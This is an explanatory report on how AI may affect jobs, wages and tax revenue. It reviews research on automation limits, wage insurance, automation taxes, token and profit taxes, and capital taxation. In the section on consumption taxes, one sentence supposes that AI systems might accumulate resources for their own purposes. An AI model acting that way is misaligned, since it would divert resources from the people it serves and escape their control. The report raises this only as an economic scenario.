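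Thompson and colleagues give sport as a case in which AI could not replace people at any price, because spectators come to watch human effort. Restrepo expects such cases to be rare. He doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI were always available, knew the patient perfectly and never tired. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Medicine supports his argument well because patients want the result. The argument applies less obviously to live music or childcare, where the person is part of what people pay for.

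Korinek and Suh expect some jobs reserved for humans to disappear over time. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving trials to people. If robots became indistinguishable from people, customers might not know whether they were paying for a human. Religious rules may keep some jobs for people for longer. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which parents pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family after the birth of a firstborn son. Fradkin suggested using a virtual priest, but a human rabbi would have to decide whether that counted.

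### How much the hardest tasks matter

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the tasks AI finds hardest will hold back growth for decades. They call such tasks weak links, because total output depends on the scarcest ones. If AI could do without limit a set of tasks that makes up a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

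where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use 0.3, which makes the tasks strong complements. Unlimited software, about 2% of the US economy, would then raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. Even unlimited amounts of 95% of all work would make output only about 3.6 times as large.

Their evidence comes from the history of US automation. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while the labour share of income fell only from 65% to 58%. If automation had stopped in 1950, productivity would have grown 87% less since then. Workers still received most of the income because the tasks left to them became more valuable.

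However, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much had been automated by asking ChatGPT to rate long lists of tasks, a step they call "heroic". Based on these estimates, machines appear to have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the gap could be as small as 0.1 points. The limit on growth also depends on σ. If σ is 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would make output 3.4 times as large.

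In their model, as in Korinek and Suh's, the labour share depends on what happens to the last tasks that people do. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows and workers end up with nearly all income. If machines eventually do everything, all income goes to owners of capital. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the labour share stays at a little over 60%.

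The last case concerns total income, not the number of jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as a set of core tasks and assumes that the job stays human until AI can do all of them. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, spread at random across jobs, a job with τ core tasks still needs a person with probability 1 − β^τ. Among jobs with ten core tasks, 99.9% would still need people when AI could do half of all tasks, 65% when it could do 90%, and about 10% when it could do 99%.

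Most job losses would therefore come near the end of automation, when it would be too late to learn much from the earlier stages. The random spread of tasks is unrealistic, though, because the tasks in a job are often similar. A copywriter's tasks resemble one another, so AI may learn them all at about the same time. Some occupations would disappear much earlier than the formula suggests, and others would last longer.

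### How soon full automation could come

Forecasts differ by many decades, largely because forecasters disagree about the last tasks to be automated. In 2023, Hinton predicted AGI in 5 to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, which they regard as extremes. If automation continues as it has in private business since 1950, yearly economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually do everything. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth is close to 10% by 2040. It then becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

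These are simulations based on assumptions, not predictions, but critics think even the fast one is too slow. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their different views of weak links.

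In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that large gains from AI will take time because they arrive only when AI can do nearly all the tasks that still need people. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI agents in 2026 already make some of these decisions, which weakens the example, but the general point still holds for physical work.

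Cost could also delay automation after AI becomes capable of it. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that, for some tasks computer vision systems can already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They add that ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient chips contributed a 45-fold gain.

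The speed of automation also affects pay. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the tasks left to people initially shrink by 1.7% a year in the slow case and 4% in the fast one. Both rates are well below the 9% at which pay grows fastest in Korinek and Suh's model, so early automation at these speeds should raise average pay if investment keeps up. Hinton's earlier dates imply much faster automation, which could make pay collapse before AI can do every task.

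Benzell and Fradkin estimated how pay and the labour share might change by a century after AGI. Benzell thought there was a more than 90% chance that the labour share would fall a long way, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but a less than 10% chance that it would be below 1%. He put the chance that average real pay would be higher than today at 70%, and Fradkin put it at about 80%. Restrepo's proof barely changed their minds, because a result about the very long run is little help in predicting any particular century.

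## Can policy protect pay itself?

Policy can help displaced workers recover some of their pay, as long as some jobs remain that AI can't do more cheaply. The strongest evidence is for wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. Retraining has also raised earnings, but the gains faded. Support for slowing automation comes from an economic model. The proposal to steer AI towards uses that help workers rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

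If AI could do every job, these measures would do much less to protect pay. In Restrepo's model, a person who competes with AI earns no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. Training would then raise pay only if it taught people to do work that takes more compute to replicate.

### Retraining and access to AI

Retraining is meant to move people from jobs where pay is falling to jobs where workers are scarce. Much of the US evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that gave training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Officials decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved more applications than others, so similar workers got different decisions partly by chance. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman 2018) uses these differences to compare approved and rejected workers.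 Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but by the end of that period they were no longer earning more each year.

The longer benefits may explain part of the gain. The fading is worrying because a new skill could lose its value much faster if AI learns it too. Suppose a laid-off clerk can take a $38,000 job now, or train for two years without pay and then earn $50,000. Training costs the clerk $76,000 in lost pay and adds $12,000 a year afterwards, so it takes more than six years of work in the new job to pay off. With benefits of $20,000 a year during the course, it takes three years. If AI takes over the new job sooner than that, the clerk would have been better off taking the $38,000 job.

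Choosing the right course is also hard. Programming once looked like a safe choice, but programmers now have the highest observed exposure to AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes subsidies for particular kinds of training or work, citing the failed forecast that AI would replace radiologists. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) cites a review of past studies which found that older workers tend to gain less from retraining, so it may do little for an accountant who loses a job at 55.

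The US Congress has nevertheless concentrated on training and collecting better data, the two priorities of the six bills on AI and jobs that members introduced in the year to March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, which would create a national board to support training.

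Cheaper access to AI is another way to raise what people can do. It could help less skilled workers most if AI simplifies skilled work, as Althoff and Reichardt predict. According to SIEPR's summary of their research, these workers could earn at least 15% to 45% more over a lifetime than they would without AI.

Subsidising AI subscriptions would probably achieve little by itself, because the adoption costs in Althoff and Reichardt's model come from training and reorganisation. Helping people learn to use AI at work is more likely to matter. The effect on wages is still a prediction, and the benefit would end once AI could do the simplified job without the worker.

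### Wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance also included wage insurance. Workers aged 50 or over could skip the training and, if their new job paid less than the old one, receive up to half the difference for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $37,000 could get $4,000 a year. The payment gives people more reason to look for work and to take a lower-paid job sooner.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To correct for this, the researchers measured the change at age 50 among workers whose firms had been denied trade assistance.

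During the first two years, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job, but this difference faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, they earned over $18,000 more than workers just too young to qualify, not counting the insurance payments. That is a gain of about a quarter over the younger workers' average total of $68,630.

Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry or move to another area, and their new jobs were no better. Their wages were not lower, although the subsidy could have led them to accept worse offers. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the payments.

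The comparison group in these results could still get training and longer benefits. An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found that wage insurance and training may have similar effects on employment and earnings in the long run. Wage insurance seems to produce these effects sooner, which is useful for people with few working years left.

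Two foreign schemes achieved less, and their rules are a likely reason.

| | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pay gap covered | Up to 50% | 75% | 50% in the first year, 30% in the second |
| Condition | Aged 50 or over | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Aged 50 or over; apply before starting the new job |
| Result | Large rise in employment for two years | Few took part; modest effect | Few took part; effect unclear |

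More than 40% of the eligible US workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them.

Wage insurance has some gaps as a response to AI. A graduate who never got a first office job has no earlier salary to insure, and so far the shortfall in jobs exposed to AI has been among young workers. Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who can't find work. Two years of payments would not be enough for an office worker whose pay falls from $100,000 to $66,500 and stays there.

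The US results also come from a small programme and might not hold if AI displaced millions of people at once. Insured workers might then take jobs that others would have got, and employers might offer lower pay because applicants would accept it. Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in areas of high and low unemployment, which is reassuring, but even the worst-hit areas in their data were in an economy with plenty of jobs elsewhere.

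A scheme for AI would also need a rule on who qualifies. Officials could check whether imports had hurt a firm, but GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Third Way, a US think tank, proposes federal wage insurance for older workers displaced by AI. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) sets out a related plan with cost estimates. Covering everyone who loses a job would avoid having to prove the cause, but the government would also pay for ordinary job changes.

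### Slowing automation for a while

Both retraining and wage insurance help people move to other jobs, which takes time. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, ask whether a government should slow automation while they move. In their model, a new machine can do the work of certain jobs, and the machine becomes cheaper over time. People leave those jobs at a steady rate. The wage of those who remain can't exceed what it costs to use the machine instead:

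wage in an automated job = cost of the machine that replaces the worker × (1 + tax rate).

A 10% tax on the machine therefore raises these workers' pay by 10%. In the long run, everyone moves to other work and benefits from the technology, so the tax should be temporary.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to routine jobs in the United States, such as data entry, which computers and industrial machines began to take over. Only about 2.7% of the affected workers left these jobs each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in them after ten years and more than half after twenty, so someone who was 45 when automation began would probably retire from the same kind of job. Affected workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000, then recovered by 2025.

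The best policy would have been a tax on automation of 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the scenario with the quickest phase-out. Automation made these workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lifetimes, but with the tax they would have lost nothing or gained up to 1%.

A tax on machines reduces output much less than slower technological progress does. Suppose firms would buy 1,000 machines at $100 each but only 900 at $110. The table compares a 10% tax with a delay in technology that leaves machines 10% more expensive to make.

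| | 10% tax | Slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Price firms pay | $110 | $110 |
| Machines bought | 900 | 900 |
| Loss to firms | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Tax revenue | $9,000 | $0 |
| Loss to the economy | $500 | $9,500 |

Most of what firms lose under the tax goes to the government, which can give it back to households. The economy loses only the benefit of the 100 machines that firms no longer buy, and those were the least useful ones. Slower progress would give workers who compete with the machines the same protection, but each machine would take more resources to make. The loss from a tax grows faster than the tax. At 20%, firms would buy 800 machines and the economy would lose $2,000.

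For routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo find no overall gain from slowing technological progress, even without a tax on automation. Their work therefore supports a modest, temporary tax on using automation, but not delaying the technology itself. They would prefer a wage subsidy for workers displaced by automation, which would not discourage useful machines, but they think governments would struggle to tell these workers from people who lose jobs for other reasons. Wage insurance comes close to such a subsidy.

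Beraja and Zorzi, economists at MIT and Dartmouth, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Displaced workers often can't borrow against the higher pay they expect later, so they suffer most in the first years. Firms ignore this and automate faster than is economically efficient. The government should then slow automation even if it does not care about inequality.

The right speed depends on how fast people can change jobs. Colombia cut its tariffs sharply over two years starting in 1990, but Lehr and Restrepo estimate that it should still have had them at a quarter of their starting level a decade later. The quick cut would have been best only if 20% of affected workers had changed jobs each year, and about 3% did. Nobody knows how quickly office workers displaced by AI change jobs. A tax can also slow these moves, because better pay in the old job gives people less reason to leave,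 which is an argument for phasing the tax out sooner.

A modest tax on AI would hardly help if AI became very cheap. If AI could do an analyst's work for $5 an hour, a 10% tax would let the analyst earn at most $5.50. Keeping the analyst's $45 wage would require an 800% tax. Slowing AI adoption also depends on workers having better jobs to move to. If AI were about to take over those jobs too, a delay would mostly help people close to retirement.

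### Steering AI towards new kinds of work

Some economists want to change the kind of AI that firms build and use. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that only technologies that create new tasks are sure to help workers. They compare three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, a certified job with median pay of $79,000 in the United States:

- One guides an untrained person through every repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for mechanics' expertise.
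- Another helps trained mechanics diagnose faults and take on harder repairs. It makes their expertise more useful, but also helps juniors compete with senior staff.
- The last one trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which is new work that hardly anyone does yet, so almost nobody loses.

Firms may choose AI that replaces workers even if another kind would be more productive. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for instance because a profitable product depends on what they know. Replacing them lets shareholders keep that extra pay. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at the tasks these workers do. They also argue that AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation, and that the pursuit of AGI draws researchers away from tools that support people.

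Their most practical proposal concerns health care and education, where the US government is a very large customer. It paid for 43% of health spending in 2023, about $2.1 trillion. When it began paying hospitals to adopt electronic records in 2009, about 10% had them, and almost all did within a decade. The government could similarly pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI, or buy software that helps teachers plan lessons for small groups. The hospital example shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that officials can pick one that raises wages.

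The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can. He points out that universal schooling also made reading, once a scarce skill, common and reduced the advantage of people who already had it, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers. An AI teaching assistant that Acemoglu and colleagues expect to help teachers might instead let many more people teach, which could lower teachers' pay. He also thinks most of their proposals don't target a specific market failure. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) uses his critique to argue that effects on jobs are too unpredictable for the federal government to steer.

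The comparison with schooling is less damaging than it looks, because Acemoglu and colleagues class the effect of tools that spread expertise as ambiguous, not bad. Newcomers gain, while existing experts may lose. Firms' wish to cut the pay of well-paid staff is also a market failure of the kind Gans asks for. His doubt about prediction is harder to answer, and some of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples support it. An AI assistant that coaches cleaners and the app that monitors Amazon's delivery drivers probably use similar technology and differ mainly in how employers use them. Acemoglu and colleagues say they can't tell which approach will win.

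Evidence on wages is missing too. Schneider Electric's AI assistant reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on how it affected their pay. In China, a delivery company gave couriers with hearing impairments a tool that converts between text and speech. These couriers had received worse reviews than others, but their reviews caught up and they went on to perform better than the rest. They clearly benefited, although few uses of AI remove such a simple barrier.

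Governments could rely less on prediction by funding small trials of AI tools in schools and clinics, measuring staff pay as well as results, and expanding what works. Even a successful tool would protect pay only while people remained better than AI at the new tasks it created. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AGI distant, and wrote in February 2026 that AI was not ready to automate most expert work. AI agents have since weakened that claim for programming and similar desk work.

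### Bargaining over how firms use AI

Workers can also negotiate over AI directly, without an official deciding in advance which uses are good for them. Hollywood screenwriters are the best-known example. They welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but AI threatened the skill studios paid them for and became a central issue in their 2023 strike.

The contract that ended the strike limited the use of AI without banning it. AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not treat AI-written text as source material, which would have lowered a writer's fee. Studios also could not force writers to use AI, and had to tell them if material they handed over came from AI. These rules protected the price of a script but did not require studios to order a minimum number of scripts. The Writers Guild counted about 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before.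 The strike took up part of that season and studios were already making fewer shows after the streaming boom, so the fall is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. But it does show that a contract can protect pay rates while the amount of work shrinks.

Bargaining works best where employers depend on the workers and earn enough to share. It can also backfire because, by the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues, a union that wins higher pay gives managers more reason to automate. A deal on pay is therefore safer if it also covers how the firm uses AI. Even then, rivals without a union can use AI freely and undercut firms whose contracts restrict it. If AI could produce a whole television series that viewers liked as much as one made by people, a contract with the established studios would protect few writers.

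Most US workers have no union to negotiate for them. Hertel-Fernandez (*Solidarity Insurance for AI*, 2026) notes that union membership is at a historic low and proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would put them in contact with workers they don't yet represent. A Brookings essay suggests joint bodies in which workers, employers and government would design how workplaces use AI. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a House bill with union support, would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts.

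### Machines and buildings for physical work

More machines and buildings would support pay if displaced office workers crowded into physical jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's model, doubling both makes pay about 23% higher when AI can do all desk work.

Governments could build more themselves, speed up permits, or lower taxes on investment. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would put some of its revenue into jobs in housing construction and infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). The type of investment matters because new workshops and clinics give displaced workers space and equipment to work with, while a data centre mainly adds AI. Building a data centre also takes many of the electricians and builders needed for workshops and clinics.

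The 23% is a model's estimate, not the measured effect of a policy. Doubling a country's stock of machines and buildings would take about 23 years if it grew by 3% a year. AI could take over most desk work much sooner, so investment would have to begin well before pay started to fall. Wage insurance is a better first response because it can start paying as soon as someone finds a new job.

Capital raises pay in this way only while machines need people to work with them. If robots could build, clean and nurse, they would work in the new workshops and clinics in place of the displaced workers.

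## Which taxes could share the gains, and what would they cost?

Taxes on consumption and on unusually high profits could probably share the gains from AI while slowing growth the least. A tax on AI itself makes most sense if it is low, temporary and meant to protect displaced workers. Heavy taxes on capital may become necessary if workers' share of income falls close to zero, but they would slow growth, and investors could escape them unless most large economies cooperated.

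### Why revenue could fall while the economy grows

Most rich countries tax labour income much more heavily than capital income, according to *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues. So when income moves from workers to owners, tax revenue falls even if total income stays the same.

Suppose a government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%. With a labour share of 60%, every $100 of income brings in $15 from workers and $6 from owners, or $21. If the labour share drops to 30%, the same $100 brings in $7.50 and $10.50, or $18. Output would have to grow by about 17% (21 ÷ 18) to restore revenue. If the labour share fell to zero, output would have to grow by 40%. Governments would probably also need to spend more on people who had lost their jobs.

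The problem is small so far. The US labour share has fallen from a little over 60% early this century to about 53%, which would cut revenue by about 4% at the tax rates in the example.

Tax revenue could fall further in the United States because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). The leading AI developers pay no federal corporate income tax because they do not make a profit. Five profitable technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Amazon paid an effective rate of 1.4% and Alphabet 7.9%, against an official rate of 21%.

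In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) considers the threat to the tax base overstated and advises governments not to redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will shrink. That advice is reasonable if labour's share of income keeps drifting down by a few points a decade, but following it would cost governments substantial revenue if the share halved.

Governments couldn't solve the problem by taxing work more. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from a tax on labour, as a share of output, is

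labour share / (1 + ε × labour share),

where ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output with a labour share of 60%, but only 26% with a labour share of 30%. US taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of GDP, so at that point a tax on work could barely replace them, and the rate would have to be above 80%.

### Who ends up paying each tax

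A firm that pays a tax often passes the cost on by raising prices or paying workers less. The table compares the main options by who probably bears the cost in the end.

| Tax on | Who ends up paying | Cost to growth | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots or AI that replace workers | Firms' owners and customers; competing workers gain | Small if the rate is low | Reclassifying equipment, or moving the work abroad |
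| Compute | Owners of data centres, then buyers of AI | Less investment in data centres | Building data centres in other countries |
| Tokens | Users of AI, or developers if their margins are high | Less use of AI by firms | Foreign suppliers, or running free models in-house |
| Unusually high profits | Shareholders | Little, if officials can identify these profits | Reporting profits in low-tax countries |
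| Capital income or wealth | Savers, and workers if investment falls | Potentially large | Moving new investment abroad |
| Land | Landowners | Almost none | Very hard to avoid |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including people who live off wealth | Little | Evasion, or doing more at home |

### Taxing robots and AI

Economists have long been wary of taxing machines because of a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that a government should tax what consumers buy, not the things firms use to make it. A tax on machines breaks this rule and leads firms to go without some machines that would have saved money.

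In later models, such as Lehr and Restrepo's, a tax on machines can still be worthwhile because governments can't easily identify and compensate the people automation has hurt. In the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), the tax is worth having only while people who trained for routine jobs before automation are still working. Younger people choose other occupations, so the best tax rate eventually drops to zero. Costinot and Werning (2023) use the measured effects of robots on pay and find that the best tax is small.

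These models were designed for machines that widened the pay gap between high and low earners. AI may narrow that gap, which would weaken the case for taxing AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* shows when a tax would still be justified.

In its model, the government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose programmers earn $50 an hour and carpenters $25, and the government tops up the income of anyone who earns $1,000 a week, which is what a carpenter makes in 40 hours. A programmer could work 20 hours, earn $1,000 and collect the top-up. The incentive to do this limits how much the government can redistribute. If AI lowers programmers' pay to $40 an hour, they need 25 hours to reach $1,000, so cutting back becomes less attractive. The best policy at this stage is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machines and buildings.

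The advice reverses once AI has pushed knowledge workers' pay so low that they would rather have manual jobs. The government then wants to help programmers, but carpenters could work less and collect the help. Cheaper AI makes that easier for carpenters, so the government should tax AI and subsidise both ordinary capital and manual work. Paying everyone a basic income does not change this result.

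The model shows whether to tax or subsidise AI, but not by how much. It also has no separate class of people who own AI, so it leaves out the main reason many people want to tax AI. Since graduates still earn far more than other workers, the model probably implies a subsidy for AI today.

### Taxing tokens and compute

The most detailed US proposal for a token tax is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes, and developers charge business customers by the token. Under the Act, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%.

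At these rates, the tax would replace little of the revenue lost to automation. The insurer that uses AI costing $6 to replace $60 of staff time on each claim keeps the other $54 as profit. With a 25% tax on labour and a 15% tax on capital, the government used to collect $15 on the $60 and now collects $9. A 3% tax on the $6 that the insurer pays for AI would recover 18 cents of the lost $6. If a developer without rivals charged the full $60 for the AI, the tax would recover $1.80.

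An extra 18 cents would not persuade the insurer to keep its staff either. This casts doubt on a claim in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, that the tax would save jobs by helping to cancel the tax break firms get for automating. The tax could save jobs this way only where AI is barely cheaper than a person.

US firms can often write off equipment faster than it wears out and also deduct the interest on the loans that paid for it. Korinek and Lockwood note that, together, these deductions can turn the tax on an investment into a subsidy. Removing them would correct the tax bias towards machines more directly than a new tax on tokens.

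Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI tokens through a value-added tax (VAT), because the harm a token tax does depends on who buys the tokens. If a person pays for a chatbot at home, the tax falls on consumption and does little harm. If an insurer pays for AI to handle claims, the tax falls on an input to production, which Diamond and Mirrlees warned against taxing. A VAT lets firms reclaim the tax on what they buy, so only the final customer bears it. A tax on compute is a tax on equipment, and Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save it for an economy in which AI itself absorbs most resources.

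Token taxes are also easy to avoid. Instead of buying tokens, a firm can run an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to use. The House bill would tax companies that deploy such models, but only if they use them to cut workforce costs. Officials would have to prove why a firm employs fewer people, which is as hard as it would be for wage insurance. Firms could also buy tokens from suppliers abroad. A VAT is harder to avoid this way because it depends on where the customer is, not where the data centre is.

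### Taxing unusually high profits

Investors put money into a project only if they expect at least a normal return, enough to make up for waiting and risk. Economists call anything above that a rent. A tax on rents doesn't discourage investment because a project that earns a rent would still be worthwhile with a smaller one.

The difficulty is to tax rents without taxing normal returns. Suppose investors need 5% a year and a firm can put $100 into a project that pays back $105 after a year. A 50% tax on the $5 profit leaves a return of 2.5%, so the firm drops the project. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, the firm deducts the full $100 when it invests, which saves it $50 in tax, and later pays tax on the $105. It has put in $50 and keeps $52.50, so it still earns 5% and goes ahead. If a firm without rivals gets back $150 on the same investment, it keeps $75 on its $50, and the government gets the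 other $75. In effect, the government pays half the cost of every project and takes half the proceeds, so it earns more than 5% only on projects that do.

This works only if the government also shares losses, which is hard to arrange. A high profit may be the reward for a risky investment that lost money for most firms. AI developers are spending heavily on a technology that might not pay off, so a later tax that ignored their early losses would discourage similar investments.

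Multinational companies can also report their profits in countries with low taxes. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax on profits, with higher rates for the most profitable companies. The tax would build on the minimum tax that governments have negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### Taxing the people who build AI

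Some of the gains from AI go to a small group of workers instead of shareholders. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, published in July 2026, has a model with three kinds of workers:

- People whom AI can replace, such as routine programmers and translators, earn less as AI improves.
- People who build AI, such as machine-learning engineers, see their pay grow faster than the economy.
- Everyone else, including doctors, teachers and managers, sees pay grow in line with the economy.

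The paper examines how much the government would have to take from the builders to compensate the people AI can replace. The table applies the paper's equations to an economy of only these two groups, in equal numbers. It shows pay before tax as a multiple of its level when firms start using AI, the point at which AI's productivity is 1.

| AI's productivity | Pay of workers AI can replace | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders so that nobody loses | Tax on builders so that the two groups earn the same |
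|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 9% | 50% |

The tax needed to prevent losses rises and then falls, because the builders eventually earn so much that a small part of their pay covers the others' loss. If the goal is equal gains, the tax has to keep rising. The right path for the tax therefore depends on a political choice about what workers are owed.

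The paper also considers an economy in which one company controls AI. A tax on that company's profits can't cover workers' losses at first, because the profits start small while the losses begin immediately. In the paper's simulation, profits cover the losses only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it. A cap on the price of AI works better, because a company without rivals raises prices, which slows the spread of AI and leaves less to share.

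In the model, taxing the people who build AI does not slow growth because everyone works the same hours whatever the tax. In reality, AI researchers can move to another country to avoid a tax. There are also few of them, and much of the money now goes to the makers of chips and data centres. The paper points out that the same reasoning applies to owners of any scarce input to AI, including compute, energy and land. Taxing those owners would raise more than taxing researchers, but it could discourage them from building more capacity.

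### Taxing what people spend

If labour income shrinks, Korinek and Lockwood would make a tax on consumption the main source of revenue. Such a tax doesn't penalise saving if its rate stays constant. With a 25% tax, someone who has $125 can buy $100 of goods today. If they save it for a year at 5%, they have $131.25 and can buy $105 of goods, so the tax doesn't reduce their 5% return.

A consumption tax also reaches existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant 37.5% rate, roughly what it would take to replace all US taxes, has the same effect as a 27% tax on wages combined with a one-off 27% tax on everyone's current wealth. The owner of an AI company pays the consumption tax when they spend their fortune, and a pensioner pays it when they spend savings from wages that were already taxed.

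Under a tax on spending, people who save little pay a larger share of their income than the rich do. But if the government returned the revenue in equal amounts, every household that spent less than the average would get back more than it paid.

Higher tax rates lead to more evasion and push people to do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a taxed dishwasher. These problems matter less than the disincentive to work does today, so Korinek and Lockwood think governments could set higher rates once few people worked for a living.

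A consumption tax would fail if most of the income from AI never became human consumption. This could happen if a few owners reinvested nearly everything, or if AI systems accumulated resources for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxation in that economy as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best tax takes about 4% of AI capital a year, which equals the rate at which people discount the future.

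If AI capital would grow by 20% a year without a tax, it would grow by about 15% a year with the 4% tax. After 20 years it would be 17 times its original size instead of 38 times. A 20% tax would make it shrink. Under a different assumption about how people weigh present against future consumption, the best rate is about 11%, so 4% is only a rough guide.

### Should governments tax capital heavily?

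*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, makes the best-known case for going further. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. In their view, when production needed both people and machines, adding machines made each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable, so the accumulation of capital limited itself.

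Full automation would remove that limit. Robots could operate other robots, so an extra robot would stay useful however many there were. Nearly all income would go to owners of capital, and those who saved most would pull further and further ahead. Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

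They accept that this would reduce growth more than it does today. In a fully automated economy, growth would come from adding capital, so a tax that reduced saving would slow growth permanently. They favour taxing large inheritances in particular, since people care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend. About half of what people leave is money they didn't live long enough to use.

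The tax would also have to be international, because investors could quickly shift their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade with a 5% return, but in less than a year with a 100% return. Moving would be even easier for robot factories, which would not need skilled workers nearby. Zucman, another economist, argued for new forms of international cooperation and modern wealth taxes in 2023, before such a fast-growing economy was widely debated.

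Trammell and Patel consider taxing land and other natural resources instead, because a tax can't drive them abroad or reduce the amount of land. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Taxing all of it away would raise, as a share of income, about a fifth of what US taxes raise now. Natural resources' share of income could grow if AI made everything else abundant, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments prepare to tax radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare-earth deposits as well as land.

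Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel's conclusion holds only in an extreme case. For workers' share to reach zero, either people must have no advantage at any task, or the return on capital must stay high enough to attract more saving however much capital there is. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes last year's chips obsolete and investors need compensation for that. The capital share could settle at 60% or 70% instead.

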